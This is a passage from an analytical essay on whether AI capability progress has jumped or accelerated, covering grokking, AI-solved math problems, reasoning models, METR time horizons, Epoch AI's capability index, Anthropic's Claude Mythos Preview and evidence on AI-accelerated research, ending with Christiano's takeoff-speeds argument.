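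This is good evidence that individual skills can appear abruptly, at least in models of up to 410 million parameters. It is also compatible with smooth scaling laws, because a model learns many such patterns at different times and the loss averages over them. A 2025 study by Sun and Wang, as summarised by Berti and colleagues, found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks across more than 5,700 public models. Pooling models from so many developers would blur some jumps. Broad benchmarks also combine many skills, so a jump in one skill barely changes the total score.

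### Grokking

Small networks can suddenly learn to solve new problems long after they have memorised their training examples, which researchers call grokking. Power and colleagues discovered this in 2022 with a two-layer transformer trained on simple artificial problems such as modular addition. The network memorised its training examples but failed on new ones. Long after its training error had stopped improving, it suddenly began to get the new ones right.

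Large language models usually see most of their training text only about once, so it was unclear whether they would behave the same way. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) examined ten saved copies of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It found a delay between the loss settling on a group of texts and performance improving on related test questions. This happened at different times for different groups, so the whole model never suddenly generalised at once. The sharp rises within groups are weaker evidence than they look, because the test questions had been sorted by when the model began answering them reliably. The delays are more informative, though they come from a single model.

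### Mathematics in 2026

An attempted proof with one fatal gap proves nothing, so steady improvement in mathematical ability can easily look sudden. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, some by AI alone and others by people with heavy AI assistance. The most resolved in any earlier year was four. The 32 also exceed the total for 1992 to 2025, so they represent more than three decades of progress at the earlier rate, which would pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

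But people set the earlier trend in solving famous open problems. These problems remain open only because every mathematician who has tried them has failed. An AI system could therefore improve for years without solving any, then solve many soon after it overtakes the experts, much as aeroplanes suddenly entered the record for crossing the Atlantic.

Scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard math problems with checkable answers, rose before the wave. *AI in math* reports that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once by October 2025. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored under 10% on the hardest tier. By June, a single model, Claude Fable 5, also from Anthropic, scored 87% on the three easier tiers and 88% on the hardest, according to the news site The Decoder.

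Scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose very steeply, but not all of the rise came from progress at the frontier. Epoch AI found that Claude models had been weaker at mathematics than their general ability suggested, so Anthropic was partly catching up. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Epoch AI also corrected 135 faulty problems and removed twelve, which raised scores across the board. Scores were then too close to the maximum to show how much models improved between June and November, when the most famous problems were solved.

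The order in which AI systems solved math problems looks more like rapid improvement than a sudden jump. In mid-2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. By July 2026 they had made significant contributions to research on their own, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. The same page describes a separate benchmark of unsolved problems sorted by importance. That summer, AI systems had still solved none of the problems in its two highest categories, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. In August OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had solved ten major problems.

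On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 more. One concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on the line down the middle of a strip. The model proved that none lie in the outer quarter of the strip. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) quotes the mathematician Tim Santens, who had thought such a result was "complete science fiction". On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the full hypothesis.

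Publishing hundreds of results on one day made the October wave look more abrupt than the progress behind it, and so did the number of attempts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and that it fully solved 63% of the 372, or roughly 6% of everything it tried. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average and cost $100 to $1,000, by the paper's very rough estimate. When attempts are that cheap, even a small chance of success per problem can yield hundreds of solutions. A model that fully solved one problem in a thousand would have produced only four from the same list.

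A threshold alone probably can't explain the speed, though. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt said on the podcast Epoch After Hours that models were at about the level of contest problems, which a strong student could solve in a couple of hours. He expected models to resolve "mildly interesting" conjectures within a year. If models could solve two-hour problems half the time in January, and that length had doubled every four months, as METR's time horizon may have been doing since 2024, they would have been solving roughly ten-hour problems half the time by October. By the formula for multi-step tasks, they would also have solved problems four times as long, or about a working week, 6% of the time. Mathematicians had spent far more than a week on many of the problems that models solved.

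This suggests that the underlying ability began to improve faster, at least in mathematics. The estimate is rough, because most of METR's tasks are not mathematical and human working time is a poor measure of difficulty for a system that knows almost the whole literature. Roman Sauer, another mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts, recognised an unusual technique of his own in the solutions to two very different problems. People may have been stuck on some of these problems mainly because nobody who knew the right technique had tried them.

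Even if improvement did speed up, a single new method may not have been the cause. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi inferred from the August results that there had been a substantial jump in scientific reasoning. That is plausible, but the results alone don't show whether the jump came from a better training method or more training compute. For the October results, OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. Even these would show only how the model worked on a problem, not how it became able to solve it.

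## Did reasoning models cause a jump or a faster trend?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Scores on broad collections of benchmarks had been rising slowly since GPT-4 in March 2023, and they have risen about twice as fast since o1. The timing makes reasoning a strong candidate for the cause of this speedup, but several other changes happened in the same months.

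### Learning from answers that a program can check

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes roughly the same amount of computation. A model that answers immediately therefore uses very little computation on a hard problem. If it writes out intermediate steps first, it uses more, and each step becomes input for the next. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought.

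To train a model to reason this way, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and learns from a score. They collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or software that has to pass a set of tests. OpenAI has not published the exact procedure behind o1, but a rule that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024 illustrates the principle. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt gets the score

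A = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.7 and each wrong one –0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less so. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing, so developers need problems near the limit of its ability.

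Nobody has to write example solutions for this. Habits such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach become more common because they lead to right answers more often, and they also make the written reasoning longer. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with its "extended thinking" switched off. Switching it on multiplied the output by another 10 to 20.

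### Precursors

The main ingredients of o1 were already public. In 2022 Google researchers gave the language model PaLM a few worked examples before each question, and it solved 57% of a set of school word problems, up from 18% when the examples contained only answers. This technique, chain-of-thought prompting, needed no further training. That year another group had a model write out its reasoning on many questions, kept the attempts that reached the right answer, trained the model on them and repeated the process.

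OpenAI had also worked on verifiers, which are models that judge solutions. In 2023 it trained one on about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. When this verifier picked the best of many attempts at competition problems, its choice was right 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a verifier trained only on final answers.

OpenAI's o1 apparently added larger-scale reinforcement learning and evidence that scores kept rising with more of this training and with more thinking time per question. As with AlphaGo, the components had close precedents, but the combination was much stronger than any of them.

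### Two measures of general progress

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) builds on the combined benchmark scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues. It gives each model an ability θ and each benchmark a difficulty b and a steepness a, then chooses all these values so that the predicted scores,

σ(a(θ − b)),

come as close as possible to the real ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

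METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates a time horizon. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An AI system then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the system's success rate against human working time, and the time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, measured by how long they take people. The AI system usually finishes much sooner.

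METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026 with 228 tasks, gives these growth rates for the leading models.

| Models included | Doubling time of the horizon | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 to 2025 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 to 2025 | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR gives no separate rate for the years before 2024. But the horizon rose from about 0.04 minutes for GPT-2 in 2019 to 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, which implies a doubling every six to eight months. The pace since 2024 has therefore been at least twice as fast as it was in those years.

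These rates depend on the tasks used. With the older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days instead of 89. METR had also measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. It did not test whether METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, in which case the human times would understate the difficulty of those tasks and the true doubling time could be different.

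### A step and a steeper line

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the speed-up was real by fitting curves to past data and comparing how well they predicted later models. It fitted eight curves to each of four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. The curves included a single straight line, a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and other models, a line with a bend, and several curves that get steadily steeper, among them a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date.

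A flexible curve can always fit old data well, so Epoch AI judged the curves on data it had not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, measured its errors on models released over the next six months, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. It also checked whether dropping any single model would change which curve ranked first.

Across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the two separate lines performed best. Reasoning models started a step above the older line and then improved two to three times as fast. Several of the steepening curves also did well on individual metrics, so the study supports an acceleration more firmly than any particular shape. The two-line description also had an advantage, because it used each model's type as well as its release date, and the researchers chose that division after reasoning models had become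 prominent.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, unlike the conditions recent training has aimed at. The test also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in pace would be hard to detect.

In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models were improving by 14 ECI points a year and non-reasoning models by 6. When o1-preview came out, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for non-reasoning models was at 132.6. This gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. By June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, the lead over an extension of the non-reasoning line had grown to nearly three years. On these figures, reasoning models brought both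 a jump and a faster trend, and the faster trend accounts for most of that lead.

### What reasoning was worth in compute

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that reasoning gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 10, meaning that it raised benchmark scores as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating training compute to benchmark score, using OpenAI's GPT models and Epoch AI's estimates of their compute. They then divided the compute at which this curve reaches o1's score by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely starting point. The gain was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and of the same order of magnitude on two mathematics tests. Comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet also gave a gain of that order, though the estimates ranged from 1 to 100.

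OpenAI probably used less than 20% more training compute for o1 than for GPT-4o, so extra training compute cannot explain a tenfold gain. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a tenfold gain equals about two years of progress. Ho and Berg think this gain plausibly exceeds the transformer's on these benchmarks. That comparison is doubtful, because the transformer's gain grows with scale and Gundlach and colleagues estimate it at far more than tenfold.

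The estimate has other weaknesses. Nobody outside the companies knows for certain which model each reasoning model started from. The curve also has to extend to amounts of ordinary training that may be impossible because not enough text exists. Finally, the estimate doesn't account for improvements in ordinary training methods that had already raised the scores of later GPT models, which probably makes the gain from reasoning look too small.

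The gain also varies widely between tests. About a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models hardly stood out on a creative writing test or on GeoBench, which involves guessing where a photo was taken.

### Better training or longer thinking?

A gain of 10 in training compute leaves out the extra compute that a reasoning model uses on every answer. The philosopher Toby Ord separated the benefit of training from the benefit of longer thinking, using Epoch AI's data on the same pair of Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with different limits on its thinking, and its score rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens it writes. Ord extended this line back to the number of tokens Claude 3.5 Sonnet used. The difference between the two models' scores at that point is the benefit of training when answer length is held fixed,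 and the rest of the improvement comes with longer thinking.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Gain from longer thinking (percentage points) | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ho and Berg had divided the gain about equally. But they attributed all of the improvement with extended thinking switched off to training, even though the newer model's answers in that mode were at least twice as long. Ord sensibly corrects for this. His straight line must fail near 0% and 100%, as he acknowledges, and this probably makes the 92% for Mock AIME too high, but he argues that any reasonable curve would still attribute most of the gain to longer thinking.

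Training taught Claude 3.5 Sonnet's successor to make good use of thirty times as many tokens, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not have done, so reasoning models were not mostly a matter of spending more on compute. The method gave models a way to turn compute into better answers, which earlier models largely lacked. However, the user pays for the longer thinking every time. At an equal budget per answer, the jump in these scores was only 4 to 9 points.

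### A break that seems to come too early

Like Ho, Denain and colleagues, Epoch AI dated the break to April 2024 when it fitted a line with one bend to the ECI record from December 2021 to December 2025. The rate rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, and the best-fitting date for the bend was 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The 90% interval for that date ran from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so it ended before o1-preview's release in September. A separate reanalysis of METR's data dropped a random fifth of the models, repeated this thousands of times, and usually placed the bend between February and May 2024. If the pace changed in the spring, the release of o1-preview cannot have caused it.

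Part of the discrepancy comes from the shape of Epoch AI's fitted line, which could bend but not step. If the record really stepped upwards in September, such a line could approximate the step only by bending early. Epoch AI's separate lines for reasoning and older models show how early the bend could be, since the reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the older one at the beginning of February 2024. A fitted bend in April is therefore compatible with a step in September. The date also varies with the data, since Epoch AI's fit to METR's time horizons put the acceleration in October 2024.

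The other part is harder to explain away, because models without long reasoning had also sped up. GPT-4 scored 126.2 on the ECI in March 2023, and almost a year later the record was only 126.5, held by Claude 3 Opus. Over the following year, the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines a year of almost no improvement with a year of 11 points, which is not far below the later rate of 14.

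Several things could have produced that fast year. GPT-4 had been well ahead of its rivals, so part of the flat year was other companies catching up. GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times as much training compute as GPT-4. Better data may also have helped. Some observers suspect that Anthropic was already using reinforcement learning on programming tasks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at writing software in June 2024 but did not produce long chains of thought. The line between reasoning and non-reasoning models is also blurry, since DeepSeek trained V3, which counts as non-reasoning, partly on the output of an early version of its reasoning model.

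This objection weakens the case for a faster trend more than the case for a jump. When the full version of o1 appeared in December 2024, it was about eight months ahead of a line rising at 11 points a year and about sixteen months ahead of the 6-point line. The slope more than doubled relative to the 6-point line but rose by only about a quarter relative to the 11-point line.

Another test is to compare companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread, argued in November 2026 that the 2024 break was specific to OpenAI, whose models pulled ahead and set the industry's pace for a while. Anthropic's models, it argued, showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement roughly doubled too. Epoch AI's published scores support this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 12 points a year from July 2023 to September 2025, then by about 22 a year until June 2026.

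If better chips or more data had driven the speed-up, it should have reached both companies at about the same time. A method that each company scaled up on its own schedule fits the pattern better, and nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's break was the same reinforcement-learning gain arriving later. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, at least half a year before its record accelerated, so long reasoning alone was evidently not enough. The amount of reinforcement learning may have mattered more, but Anthropic does not publish how much it uses.

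### Where the answers are hard to check

The three metrics that accelerated mostly measure mathematics and programming. Companies have worked hardest on these subjects, and a program can check the answers, as this kind of training requires. Epoch AI warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

In November 2026, METR added tasks that call for judgement to its evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Weak performance in 2026 does not show that improvement has been slow, because nobody gave the models of 2023 the same tasks.

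The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work is also large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projected time horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the projections implied. That is only four months, and the internal data do not reach back to 2024, so they cannot show whether reasoning models changed the pace of real work. But they are a good reason not to treat a 17-fold yearly rise in METR's horizon as a 17-fold rise in usefulness.

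A difference in level between subjects is normal for this measure. METR (2026) found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model must operate a computer by looking at the screen.

### Has the faster trend ended?

Early in 2026 some forecasters expected the speed-up to be temporary, because expanding reinforcement learning had required little extra compute only while it was small. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the compute that a company uses for ordinary training, multiplying it by ten raises the company's total training compute by 9%. A second tenfold increase raises the total by about 80%, and a third makes it five and a half times larger. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total supply of compute.

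One forecast of this kind was that the time horizon's doubling time would return to its old value of seven months by 2027. By then, two years of doubling every three and a half months would have made horizons about ten times longer than under the old trend, a gain equal to two years of progress at the old rate. On this view, reasoning models caused a one-time jump spread over two years, which only looked like a lasting change in slope.

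The phase when reinforcement learning took little compute may have ended early for some companies. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning used about 10% as much compute as ordinary training for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and between 10% and 100% as much for xAI's Grok 4, released three months later. If the argument is right, progress should have slowed soon afterwards.

Growth in the ECI record had not slowed by the middle of 2026. The record rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No model then set a new record before mid-August, when Epoch AI's data end. The trend line had reached 164.5 by then, 2 points above the best score. That shortfall was within the range Epoch AI expected, and there had been gaps of two or three months between records before.

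METR's older tasks are little help in telling a jump from a faster trend. In May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In its November update, METR included much longer tasks and, according to Newsroom America, found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report METR's estimate that the company is now advancing about twice as fast as before, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025, when the industry's record was already rising quickly. METR guessed that AI systems' contribution to research accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, whereas nostalgebraist would credit much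 of it to reinforcement learning. If METR is right, help from AI could be hiding a decline in what reinforcement learning still adds, and the benchmark record alone cannot separate the two effects.

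## Did Claude Mythos Preview break the trend in 2026?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that the company decided not to release it publicly. Only a limited group of partners could use it, to secure their own systems. Anthropic reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores and attributed it to research advances that it did not disclose. Of the recent cases, this one comes closest to a jump caused by an undisclosed insight.

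### Anthropic's slope-ratio test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview introduced a test for whether AI progress has sped up. Under its safety policy, Anthropic watches for the point at which help from AI compresses two years of AI progress into one. The company measures the overall pace first, because if progress has not sped up, AI is probably not speeding it up.

Anthropic scores its models on the Anthropic ECI (AECI), which combines benchmark results in the same way as Epoch AI's index but uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It keeps the models that set a new company record, chooses one as a breakpoint, and fits one straight line to the models before it and another to those after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 1 would mean no change of pace.

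Anthropic tried three breakpoints, the three models before Mythos Preview. The table gives the lowest and highest results.

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Opus 4.6 came out only 61 days before Mythos Preview, so with the break at Opus 4.6, the later line is fitted to only two models. Over such a short period, an error of one point in either score changes the slope by 6 points a year and the ratio by almost 0.4. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the ratio would have been about 2.9. Mythos Preview's score is also uncertain, because Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for the model, which left few to determine its position on the scale.

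Measuring the distance from the old trend line is more reliable than dividing slopes. Anthropic did this in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which it announced nine days after Mythos Preview. The old line rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, equal to about five months (0.43 years) of progress. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the same line, which is less than a month ahead and within the normal scatter.

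A one-time step of that size would produce the ratios in the table. Suppose the underlying rate had stayed at 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview had scored 5.8 points above the trend. A line from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview would then be about 3.6 times as steep as the old trend line, and a line from Opus 4.5 would be about 2.2 times as steep. The test could therefore show in April that something unusual had happened, but not that progress had sped up. Anthropic said it did not know whether the new slope would continue.

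### Secret research or a larger training run?

Anthropic concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, and it gave external reviewers more detail. It refers to both "the advance" and "advances", so it is unclear whether there was a single insight.

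The company also doubted that AI assistance could have had such a large effect. Its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But research also needs computing power to test ideas, and Anthropic calculated that a fourfold gain in productivity would speed up overall progress less than twofold. The models that helped to build Mythos Preview were also weaker than it was. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay from spring 2026, staff had put the productivity gain from Opus 4.6 at about twofold. Anthropic also looked into several early reports that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself, and found that the contributions were smaller than reported. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified.

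The main rival explanation is a larger training run. The same essay notes that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. If Anthropic trained it on at least as much text, the run used at least five times the compute. GPT-4.5, with roughly ten times the compute of GPT-4, scored 11 points higher on Epoch AI's index. Better methods produced part of that gain, so on this comparison a fivefold increase in compute would add at most about 8 points. Scale alone could therefore explain the 5.8-point gap, if the two indices are roughly comparable. However, prices are weak evidence of size. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that the run used about 10²⁷ FLOP, which is close to the industry's long-run trend.

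Opus 4.7 gives some support to the explanation from scale. A method that improved every model should also have helped Anthropic's next release, but Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on the earlier trend line. Anthropic may still have found a new method. It may have come too late for Opus 4.7, since the two models were announced so close together, or it may help mainly in very large models, as the transformer did.

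Outsiders can use the many benchmark scores Anthropic published to estimate how far ahead the model was, but they cannot work out the compute-equivalent gain of the secret research because Anthropic has not disclosed the method or the compute it used.

A similar change occurred at OpenAI around March 2026, when its models' pre-training loss suddenly began to fall faster. METR reported on the change in November. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offered the ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model in similar terms. It is unknown whether Mythos Preview also benefited from such a backlog.

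### How far ahead was it by outside measures?

The AECI trend includes only Anthropic's models. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of public data from May 2026, compared Mythos Preview with models from every company. It recalculated the model's score on Epoch AI's index from published results and got 160.4, one month ahead of the industry's trend (range: one month behind to 3.7 months ahead). With a better selection of benchmarks, the score rose to 161.5 and the lead to two months. Converting the AECI score directly to Epoch AI's scale gave 161.

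All three calculations gave nearly the same score, so the lead shrinks from five months to one or two mainly because they use different trends. Anthropic had been behind its rivals on Epoch AI's index, so part of the apparent leap in its own record was catching up.

Even a lead of one or two months depends on the date used for the model. The analysis dates other models from their public release, but Mythos Preview from its announcement to a few partners. Memorised answers may also have helped the model. It scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, although OpenAI had found in February that at least 16% of the problems were faulty. Anthropic argued that memorisation was not the main reason for the improvement.

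METR's time horizon measurement doesn't show whether Claude Mythos Preview broke the trend, because METR could establish only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 to 14 hours two months earlier. If the horizon had kept doubling every 89 days, it would have reached 19 to 23 hours by the time of Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview could therefore be below the trend, on it or far above it.

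The largest lead appears in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

| Measure | Trend it is compared with | Months ahead | Range |
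|---|---|---|---|
| AECI | Anthropic's own models | 5 | – |
| General capability, *How good is Mythos?* | All companies | 1 to 2 | –1 to 4.5 |
| Cybersecurity, *How good is Mythos?* | All companies | 0.75 | 90th percentile 2.6 |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI | All companies | 7 | 3 to 13 |

The two cybersecurity estimates differ by a factor of nine. The lower one comes from fitting a separate trend to each test and combining the results, and it puts GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead than Mythos Preview. Epoch AI gives two reasons why comparisons made that spring could have missed a real difference. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. Many of the tests were also close to their maximum scores, whereas Epoch AI could add harder tests that came out later. Epoch AI's estimate is therefore better for the finished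 model, although its interval is wide.

Some of the most quoted results were less abrupt than they sounded. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the attack's 32 steps in its best attempt, so this is another case of gradual improvement crossing a threshold.

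The evidence for a leap in finding vulnerabilities, rather than exploiting them, is also mixed. At 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with that much money. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, which had been heavily audited and which its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools.

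### Where later models landed

Only later models could show whether Mythos Preview was a one-time step or the start of a steeper trend. In June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and described it as only modestly better at cybersecurity than Mythos Preview, but two months is too short to tell which it was.

More evidence was available by November. From August to October, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

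The estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic had not released. According to Mowshowitz, the public models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no change in the rate afterwards. The unreleased models do not fit that pattern, and adding more of them recently raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Another possibility is that progress both jumped and sped up. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph under several assumptions and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. The jump would then account for some of the rise that METR, using a single steeper line, attributes to faster progress. The graph has few points and large error bars, so it can't show which version is right.

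By then, the smaller Opus models were catching up. dprkay found that without the Mythos models, Anthropic's scores were rising by almost 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 along the Mythos line. Opus 5.5, released in September, was already close to that line. Anthropic may have trained the Opus models partly on Mythos output. If so, the faster rise is temporary, because a model that learns from a stronger one gains less as the gap closes.

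The change was smaller for the industry as a whole. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4, which is closer to the steady rise in Epoch AI's public index.

### How much of the faster pace comes from AI?

METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration concerns a different period from Anthropic's statement in April. Anthropic was explaining the research that led to Mythos Preview, which its staff did with weaker models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was describing October 2026 and thought factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025. Human researchers could therefore have produced the step in April, and AI could have produced much of the faster progress after it.

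METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. That makes the larger-run explanation unlikely for the trend as a whole, but it does not exclude an unusually large run for one model. It also leaves out the compute that researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt:

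Rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

To double the rate through labour alone, a company would need about 3.5 times as much labour. If it also doubles its research compute, it needs only twice as much labour, and compute then accounts for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. Counting this compute separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

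Hiring also contributed. Of the eleven Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report, two mentioned it, and one of them considered it the most important factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic removed that explanation from the published text. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought adds that some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, as it did when reinforcement learning opened up new gains, rather than from more research effort.

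The details that might decide between these explanations remain secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, the closest thing to a direct measurement of how much Anthropic's new methods help.

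Anthropic's public and private accounts have also differed. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has probably passed the twofold mark in its safety policy. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence.

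## Could one undisclosed insight give its owner a sudden lead?

Anthropic kept the research behind Claude Mythos Preview secret, yet the model was at most a few months ahead of the industry in general capability. A larger secret advance could put its owner years ahead before rivals knew it existed. This is less likely if important advances usually follow weaker versions that rivals can see and copy.

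### The argument that a worse version comes first

Building a slightly worse version of something is easier than building the thing itself, so somebody usually builds the worse version first. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applied this to the most powerful AI. He argued that a system slightly less capable than a world-changing one would itself change the world almost as much. He therefore expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it ever doubled within a single year. He called this a "slow takeoff", although the economy would grow by about 19% a year over those four years.

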